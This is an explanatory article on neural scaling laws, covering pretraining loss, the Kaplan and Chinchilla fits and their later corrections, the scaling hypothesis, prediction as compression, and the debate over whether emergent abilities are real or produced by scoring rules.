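# How far AI capabilities can be predicted from scale and architecture

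## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it, chiefly the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of arithmetic operations. Such formulas have described large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, over many orders of magnitude, and companies use them to plan training runs they can afford only once. The error in these formulas is the model's average error at predicting text. Researchers disagree about how well this error predicts what a new model will be able to do. Some think ability follows from scale, some think nobody can predict particular abilities, and others think the design of today's models sets a limit that more scale will not overcome.

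### How developers make a language model

A model's architecture is the fixed design that determines how the parts of its network connect. Nearly all large language models since 2018 have used an architecture called the transformer. A transformer turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, and each position draws on information from earlier ones. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The layers' computations depend on the network's parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. Programmers write only the learning procedure, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its account of emergent abilities. They do not enter individual facts, such as that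 apples grow on trees.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a very large body of text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjust the parameters a little so that this token would have been more probable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a rule of thumb that is still the common way to estimate compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations. Each token requires about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs about 6 × N × D operations. For example, the name of Marin Community's small 33-layer model, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, lists 3 × 10^20 operations, 6.7 billion parameters and 7 billion tokens. The rule gives 2.8 × 10^20 operations for a model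 of that size trained on that many tokens.

Everything after that is post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that succeed, such as programs that pass their tests. A finished model also uses compute when it answers, roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 140 billion operations per token, and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its answer, can run to thousands of tokens. Post-training and using more compute to answer can both improve a model's abilities a great deal, but the classic scaling laws cover only pretraining. CSET notes that asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics without more training.

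### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is a model's average penalty per token when predicting text it has not seen. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "the capital of France is", "door" 0.25 after "she opened the", and "Thursday" 0.02 after "the parcel arrived on", and those words do come next, the penalties are 0.22, 1.39 and 3.91, and the loss is their mean, 1.84. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over about six candidates each time, with the right one always among them, would have a loss of 1.84.

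Loss is measured in nats, a unit named after the natural logarithm. Losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some constants in their fits depend on the vocabulary and so have no fundamental meaning.

### From learning curves to Chinchilla

Theorists had long expected error to fall as a power of the number of training examples, usually with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. Under such a power law, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested this at the Chinese company Baidu on machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on subsets of each data set, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best network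 size for each subset, which took about 50 years of processor time in all. Error followed a power law in all four fields, but it fell much more slowly than theory had suggested, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. For models that predict words, the exponent was about −0.066, so doubling the data cut the loss by only 4 or 5%.

Hestness and colleagues also sketched the whole learning curve. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. Its error then falls as a power law over a long range of data sizes, and finally levels off at a value that more data cannot reduce. None of their real applications had reached this flat part. Better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper, and researchers who later compared architectures have had to account for this result.

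Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, did the same for transformers, using models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Their equations let the loss fall toward zero, though the researchers knew the trends had to level off, since nobody can predict human text perfectly. They calculated that the equations would start to contradict one another at around 10^12 parameters and a loss of about 1.7, though the parameter estimate could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction.

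"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also used its fits to recommend that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to balance model size and data was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the discrepancy to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model and is gradually lowered during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule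 for runs of every length, which made short training look less effective than it is. Their models were also mostly smaller, and the scaling curve bends slightly at larger sizes. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, DeepMind's model of 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on over four times as much data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in dozens of academic subjects.

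Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users now use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

The 2020 trends were real and extremely regular. They still misled people about how to spend money, because a choice in the experimental set-up had skewed the exponents.

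### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their runs in a single equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which scaling cannot remove because the preceding words seldom determine the next one. A/N^α is the extra loss that even a perfectly trained network would have because it has only N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Fitting the equation to the measured losses gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

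For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion, so the size term is 0.083, the data term is 0.163, and the loss comes to 1.94. If a developer had ten times the compute and split it evenly, size and data would each grow by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and the loss would fall to 1.86. The model's uncertainty about the next token would go from the equivalent of an even choice among 6.9 tokens to an even choice among 6.5.

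These constants need a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They could not get the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the colours and positions of the dots in a published figure. The published equation matched these points badly, partly because of rounding. The original paper gives β as 0.28, but its source file has 0.2849, and at a hundred billion tokens the difference shifts the data term by about 13%. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original authors later confirmed. The confidence intervals it produced were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

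| Chinchilla's predicted loss | Constants of 2022 | Constants of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The total losses predicted by the two sets of constants differ by only 2 or 3%, but the room they leave for improvement differs much more. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the lowest possible loss, E, under the older constants and 0.16 above it under the newer ones, which is about a third less. Nobody has measured E directly. It is an extrapolation to infinite model size and infinite data, and it depends on the whole fit. It is also a lower limit on prediction error for one body of text, and an upper limit on ability can't be inferred from it. The correction strengthened the case for the recommended ratio of training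 data to model size. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the other two methods in the same paper, and the corrected ones imply about 20.

### How far the formula extrapolates

Loss forecasts are very accurate under good conditions. Marin, a group that trains language models in the open, published a forecast for the largest run in its Delphi suite before carrying it out. The run used 10^23 operations to train a model with 25 billion parameters. The group reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

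The accuracy of these forecasts depends on the training conditions, though, and on the method of fitting. All the Delphi models share one architecture and one recipe for data and learning rate, which the team designed so that small runs would resemble large ones. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for seven of the larger Delphi runs. The Delphi team's forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla equation fitted to 81 of the smaller runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much.

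Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how such gaps arise. They took four published sets of training runs, fitted the Chinchilla equation in the usual way, and then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the fitting procedure does not find the best constants. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the optimum still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

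Both results hold because the curve is so flat. In the worked example, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 1.7 times the compute, so a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the compute estimate, and an even larger one near the floor. Predicting the loss a planned run will reach is therefore much easier than predicting how much compute a desired loss will need.

The form of the equation is also open to doubt. Because it adds separate terms for size and data, it implies that more data helps a small model as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two grids totaling several hundred runs and found that size and data reinforce each other. The Chinchilla equation did well in the middle of the grids but erred by several percent at the corners, where a large model had little data or a small one had a great deal. They instead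 raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. For runs larger than any in the fit, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. Many commercial models fall at the corners because developers now deliberately train small models on very large amounts of data.

### Loss, abilities and dates

Even a perfect loss forecast would not show what a model with a loss of 1.86 can do. The equation has no term for arithmetic, programming or persuasion. The drop from 1.94 is an average over all kinds of text, and very different changes can produce it. The right token might become about 7% more probable everywhere, or twice as probable at one position in ten and unchanged elsewhere. The tokens at those positions might be the answers to sums or the rhymes in song lyrics.

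Performance improves unevenly with scale. Across the 255 transformers trained for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), the performance gaps between academic subjects narrowed with scale, while relative performance on regional dialects of English rose or fell depending on population size.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) try to identify which skills a model gains from extra parameters. They start from the loss equation, in which unlimited data eliminates the data term but not the size term, so a small model has some loss that more data cannot remove. By the 2022 constants, no model under about 3 billion parameters could match Chinchilla, however much text it had; by the 2024 constants, the threshold is nearer 11 billion. Huang and colleagues then added new tasks to the training text of models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, controlling how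 often each task appeared. Only the larger models learned the rare and complicated ones. In a small network, common material overwrites what the network learned from a rare example before the next such example appears. A large network can fit the common material well, after which that material causes only weak adjustments and the rare skill can build up. This links scale to ability, but forecasting a skill this way would require knowing how rare and how complicated it is in the training data, and nobody has those figures for skills such as finding flaws in software.

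The dispute tends to treat three separate predictions as one. Scaling laws make the first, which is a model's loss given its compute. Predicting a model's abilities from its loss requires a further relation, such as those that researchers now fit between loss and scores on particular tests. Predicting when those abilities will arrive depends on how much companies will spend, how fast chips improve and what researchers discover, and the Chinchilla equation contains no date. CSET similarly separates the economic question of how large next year's models will be from the scientific question of what a model of a given size can do.

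When researchers write about surprise, they usually mean that abilities are hard to predict from loss. Kaplan and colleagues already expected this difficulty, and compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) centres on the contrast between predictable loss and less predictable abilities. It compares a single task, which is a tiny slice of everything a model predicts, to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. Its best-known example is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

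Surprise about timing is a separate matter, since progress can come sooner or later than expected. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of too little progress, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Many public forecasts combine assumptions about spending, improvement in training methods, and the ability that comes with a given loss. CSET describes a 2021 competition in which researchers predicted test scores for 2022 and came out far too low. That miss alone does not show which of the three they underestimated.

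## The view that ability follows from scale

Some researchers think the surprising gains of recent years were predictable from loss curves. They argue that a model that predicts text better must know more or reason better, and that it was clear loss would keep falling as companies spent more on compute.

The view grew out of an observation about research methods in Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a computer scientist, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. In chess, Go and speech recognition, researchers who relied on search or learning eventually outperformed those who built in their own knowledge of the subject. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. The available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding human knowledge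 is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and the general methods do better. Sutton gave no curve or dates for these gains, and he did not favour text prediction or any particular architecture.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on GPT-3. He defines the strong scaling hypothesis as the view that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. On this view, such behaviour emerges because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on a large amount of varied data.

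### From better prediction to new abilities

Branwen starts by arguing that a model needs knowledge of the world to predict text well. A model that doesn't know that ice cream freezes in a freezer, or that the dead stay dead, will sometimes predict the wrong word. He then traces the order in which a model would learn. With no knowledge, it needs 8 bits to identify each character, where a bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. Learning letter frequencies reduces this to about 5 bits, learning spelling to between 3 and 4, and learning associations between words to just under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

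After that, learning a whole skill can barely reduce a model's loss. Branwen gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random has a loss one bit higher than a model that understands pronouns, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Errors of reasoning affect the average even less. Branwen concludes that the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable, since they require most of what people call intelligence.

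A model could also lower its loss by memorizing, which Branwen thinks small or briefly trained networks do. But a table of memorized sums grows with every sum it covers, while a procedure for addition stays the same size and also works on new sums. With enough text, the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict, and the network may switch to it suddenly. Huang and colleagues' experiments fit part of this account, since only their larger models learned the rare and complicated tasks.

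GPT-3 continued Kaplan and colleagues' loss trend well beyond their data. The rest of the argument concerns the supply of compute, which depends on prices and budgets, and these also follow trends. Branwen noted that decades earlier the roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated the price of computing and predicted that systems somewhat below human level would first appear in the 2020s. Branwen estimated that a model with trillions of parameters would cost 10 to 100 million dollars, which large companies could easily afford. The research group Epoch AI later examined this step in detail in its report "AI in 2030" (2025). Epoch extended the trends in compute, investment and test scores to the end of the decade, and judged that chips, power and data would probably allow them to continue.

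However, budgets depend on decisions, which Branwen misjudged. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race between companies, but one was under way within three years.

### Why prediction is compression

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the most recent version of the argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Perplexity is the pretraining loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices, such as 6.9 for Chinchilla. Pachocki treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent because of a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

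If a sender and a receiver have the same language model, the sender can use fewer bits for tokens that the model rates as more probable. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so in the three examples from the previous section "Paris" takes 0.32 bits, "door" 2 bits and "Thursday" 5.64 bits. Standard coding methods come within a couple of bits of the sum over all tokens, even for a long text. The average number of bits per token is therefore the pretraining loss in nats multiplied by 1.44, and a model that predicts better produces smaller files.

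In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) measured compression on news articles published a year after the release of the language models he used. The compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text. Alibaba's Qwen3 models needed 0.80 bits with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.60 with 14 billion. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which is full of invented words, the 14-billion-parameter model needed 1.87 bits per byte.

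Greene also points out that the receiver needs the model to unpack the file. Even the smallest model takes up 600 megabytes, while his news sample was one megabyte. A big enough model could "compress" a text perfectly by storing a copy of it. In pretraining, however, the text is much larger than the model. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens come to about 5.6 trillion bytes, if a token averages four. At Chinchilla's loss of 2.8 bits per token, that text would shrink to roughly 490 billion bytes, and the parameters would add 70 billion at one byte each. The network is far too small to store the text, so it must have learned regularities in it.

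Shannon's theorem does not show which regularities a network has found, or whether finding them amounts to intelligence. People who guess the next character of English text achieve about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen proposed a test by asking how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted every string as well as a person does. By Greene's figures, a model with only 14 billion parameters scores below 0.7 on recent news, where a character is about one byte, yet it is far from able to do all the writing and reasoning that people do. The comparison is rough, because the texts differ and Shannon's own estimates for English ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits. Still, a model can match people on average by predicting names and stock phrases better than they do, while doing worse on the rare sentence that takes careful thought. An average therefore cannot show whether a model predicts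 every string as well as a person does, which is what Branwen's test requires.

### Which skills, and when

Even if loss can fall only when a model gains new skills or knowledge, the loss curve doesn't show which skill comes next. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Branwen had conceded six years earlier that he knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where GPT-3's abilities would appear, and that he didn't know what a larger model would learn.

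He tried to estimate how much improvement was left. He calculated that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and that a thousand times more compute would reduce it to 1.24. But 3.3 is in bits and 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats was 2.3, so the drop was about 25%, and even that figure compares losses on different texts. The correction helps his case in one way, because the further 28% drop he projected would be slightly larger than the one that came with GPT-3's new abilities. It also shows that a percentage means little by itself, since a reader in 2020 could have taken a drop of either 50% or 25% as the explanation for the same abilities. In addition, Kaplan and colleagues expected their equations to break down at a loss of around 1.7, well above the projected 1.24.

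One of several answers from people who hold this view is that they can predict which abilities models will gain without predicting when. They argue that any skill people show in writing and a model lacks adds to the model's loss, so the model must acquire that skill if its loss falls far enough. This is plausible but almost impossible to refute, because a missing skill may always appear at a slightly lower loss.

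Another answer is to forecast a model's overall strength without predicting its individual skills. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling study and now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That is useful to a company planning a training run, but no one could tell from it that the next model will be able to find flaws in software.

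Some people who hold this view also extrapolate from scores on a particular test. Branwen looked at the graphs for GPT-3 and estimated by eye that models would master WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by about 10 trillion parameters. This predicts a particular ability, and of the three answers it comes closest to meeting Yudkowsky's objection. But the method requires earlier scores on the same test, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to measure. Branwen remarked that nothing in GPT-3's results on several standard tests would have led a reader to expect the range of things it could write.

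### Surprise and architecture

On this view, people were surprised because they had not looked at the scaling curves or did not believe the trend would continue. Branwen complained that researchers paid remarkably little attention to GPT-3 when OpenAI released it, and that experts who forecast AI progress had no coherent model of it and learned nothing from their failed predictions. He had himself been highly sceptical of scaling in 2004, and shortly before GPT-3 he thought the curves had started to bend.

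That accounts well for people who expected progress to stop, but less well for people who trusted the curve and were still surprised. Pachocki has access to better loss data than almost anyone, yet in a September 2026 essay, "An Alien Mind", he described large training runs as inscrutable experiments whose results often astonish OpenAI's own staff, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*.

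People who hold this view see architecture mainly as a source of efficiency. Branwen thought that even recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, would probably have worked, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly that it took less compute to train. He called GPT-3's own design obsolete. Hestness and colleagues also found that better architectures lowered learning curves without making them steeper. If that holds generally, a better architecture has much the same effect as a larger training budget.

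Branwen recognized that a severe inefficiency can be almost the same as a limit. Some algorithms can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. If transformers needed that kind of scale to learn abstract reasoning, they could not learn it in practice, even if nothing ruled it out in principle. The loss curves have not bent, which is evidence against such a barrier, though an architecture could fail at some rare skill without visibly bending the curve.

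### Compute alone, or compute plus research

The view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, scaling up today's architecture and training methods with more compute is enough. In the weak version, more compute is enough when combined with ordinary research progress, such as cleaner data, cheaper training and better reinforcement learning, without a fundamentally new idea. Branwen used "weak scaling hypothesis" for a different belief, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must find the right algorithm for each part of a brain-like system before scaling it.

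The evidence since 2020 favours the weak version. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found a similar pattern in models whose weights anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75%. So progress would have been roughly half as fast if pretraining loss had not improved, though Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models.

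Anthropic's figures also weaken the strong version of this view. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company who also co-wrote the 2020 scaling study, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, so 10^26 is only about 300 times as much. Nobody has tested whether a model trained with the methods of 2020 and 300 times GPT-3's compute would match a Claude model of 2026, but few researchers would expect it to.

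A defender of the strong version can reply that reinforcement learning and long chains of thought also use compute, so o3 shows the value of scale too. That is fair, but nobody could have predicted o3's performance from the pretraining curves. Pachocki's word "harnessing" suggests a different reply, that later training draws out intelligence the pretrained model already has. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it. On that account, GPT-4o may already have contained much of what o3 could do. The equal losses are compatible with this, but a forecaster who knew GPT-4o's loss exactly could still have missed the 22-point gain.

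Branwen's own expectations were closer to the weak version than his definition suggests. He called text prediction a big part of the picture but not all of it. He also imagined a model 100 times larger than GPT-3, trained on images and video as well as text. It would be the core of a reinforcement learning agent that practised thousands of tasks such as programming, which is roughly what companies have since built.

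The weak version, however, requires a second forecast, of how quickly researchers will find improvements, and no scaling law supplies one. OpenAI's loss figures do not separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods because, as Raschka notes, the company plotted them by date and not by training compute. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, but a chart by date cannot show how much of the acceleration came from compute.

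## The view that particular abilities cannot be foretold

Other researchers accept that loss falls predictably but deny that anyone can use it to predict which abilities the next model will have. They cite tests on which models of very different sizes all score close to chance, but a still larger model does far better.

Ganguli and colleagues described three such cases. The first was GPT-3's three-digit addition. The second was MMLU, where each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The third was a set of programming problems. Google's models improved very little on these over a hundredfold increase in size, but when the size then doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13%.

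Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination explained much of how AI companies behave. A company can justify an expensive training run because it knows the model will be better on average. The company then releases it without knowing most of what the model can do.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave these abilities their name. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected eight examples from five families of models. In each, the score stays near chance as training compute grows, then climbs steeply past some threshold. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations and Google's LaMDA models at about 10^23. Some techniques also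 worked only above a certain size. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, began to improve results at around 10^23 operations.

The flat part of such a curve can lead researchers to mistake a lack of scale for a flaw in the design. This happened with Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also did no better than chance. But Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without the proposed changes after about 2.5 × 10^24 training operations.

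Four of the eight examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that Srivastava and colleagues assembled from many contributors in 2022. Bowman (2023) points out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that the overall score across 202 of these tests rises with scale, but scores on a single test may climb gradually, jump, stay flat, fall, or swing up and down.

Srivastava and colleagues also devised a measure of abruptness, which divides the total gain across model sizes by the typical step from one size to the next. If five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, the gain is 80 points and the typical step is 20, so the value is 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80%, the typical step is 1 and the value is 80. In the second case, someone who had seen only the first four scores would probably have expected the fifth to be about 4%.

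Bowman compares training a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because the company can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can't say which ones or prepare for them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in a 2024 post on their blog, AI Snake Oil, arguing that no scaling law covers new abilities, so nobody has grounds for confidence that further scaling will keep producing them. They suspected that models learn only tasks represented in their training data, in which case new abilities would stop appearing once additional data no longer included new tasks.

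The post is right that no law guarantees new abilities, but no law rules them out either. Its suggestion that useful scaling might already be over in 2024 was therefore also a forecast without a law to support it. Models have gained many abilities since then, though partly through reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought.

### The objection that scoring creates the jumps

An ability is called emergent if it appears suddenly and nobody could have predicted when. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes both features, in many reported cases, to how researchers score answers.

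If a model must write an answer of 20 symbols and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^20. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the share of fully correct answers rises from 12% to 82%.

| Accuracy per symbol | Loss per symbol, in nats | Average number of wrong symbols | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 6 | 0.08% |
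| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

Researchers who count wrong symbols see steady progress down the table, while those who count only perfect answers see almost none in the first two rows and then a leap. Small tests make the leap look sharper. A model with a 0.70 chance of getting each symbol right gets about one answer in 1,250 entirely right, so on a test of 100 questions it will almost certainly score zero and seem to lack the ability.

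Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in another way. A model usually gets credit for a question only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, the probability of the correct one can rise from 10% to 49% without changing the model's score, but at 51% the model gets full credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account by asking four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only exact answers, the longer sums produced the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula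 implies, although the errors in real answers are not independent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined which scoring rules in BIG-bench went with abrupt gains. Such gains appeared under at most five of the 39 rules in use. Two rules, exact match and multiple-choice credit, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had listed by hand, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use these two rules. As a more direct check, the paper rescored multiple-choice tests on which LaMDA had shown a jump, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

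Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a cutoff they had chosen, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. In another experiment, transformers classified handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but a jump appeared when a model got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly.

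The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the published ones. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper also makes a statistical point that has received less attention, which is that with so many combinations of test, scoring rule and model family, a few would probably show a jump by luck. BIG-bench has at least 220 tests, about 40 scoring rules and about ten families of models, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper says about a million).

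Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-bench tests with abrupt gains, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because it did not let anyone predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

### Why the full answer still matters

One reply is that people who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right. A sum with most of its digits right is still wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of her jump increases gradually with training, while her chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Both measurements are correct, but the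 second is the relevant one if she has to clear the hurdle.

The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. A model that completes each step correctly 98% of the time finishes a 100-step task without an error 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Companies sell models to do such work, so an abrupt gain in finished tasks is real for the customer even if nothing changed abruptly inside the model.

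Such a gain could still be predictable. A researcher who knew the number of steps and could measure the accuracy of each in small models could estimate when the whole task would become feasible. Several methods for forecasting test scores build on this idea. Windows on Theory doubts that this will work in general, because people often don't know how to divide a task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it.

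Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the scoring-rule objection had fully ruled out emergence. By then the question had become whether experiments would still show any jumps in performance under a different scoring rule.

### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at the company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their test scores against pretraining loss. The three largest training runs produced models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On each of 12 tests, models of different sizes fell on a single curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner.

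On eight of the tests, which included trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese examination called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. The 28 smaller models, which were trained from scratch on at most 500 billion tokens each, stayed close to chance on all four.

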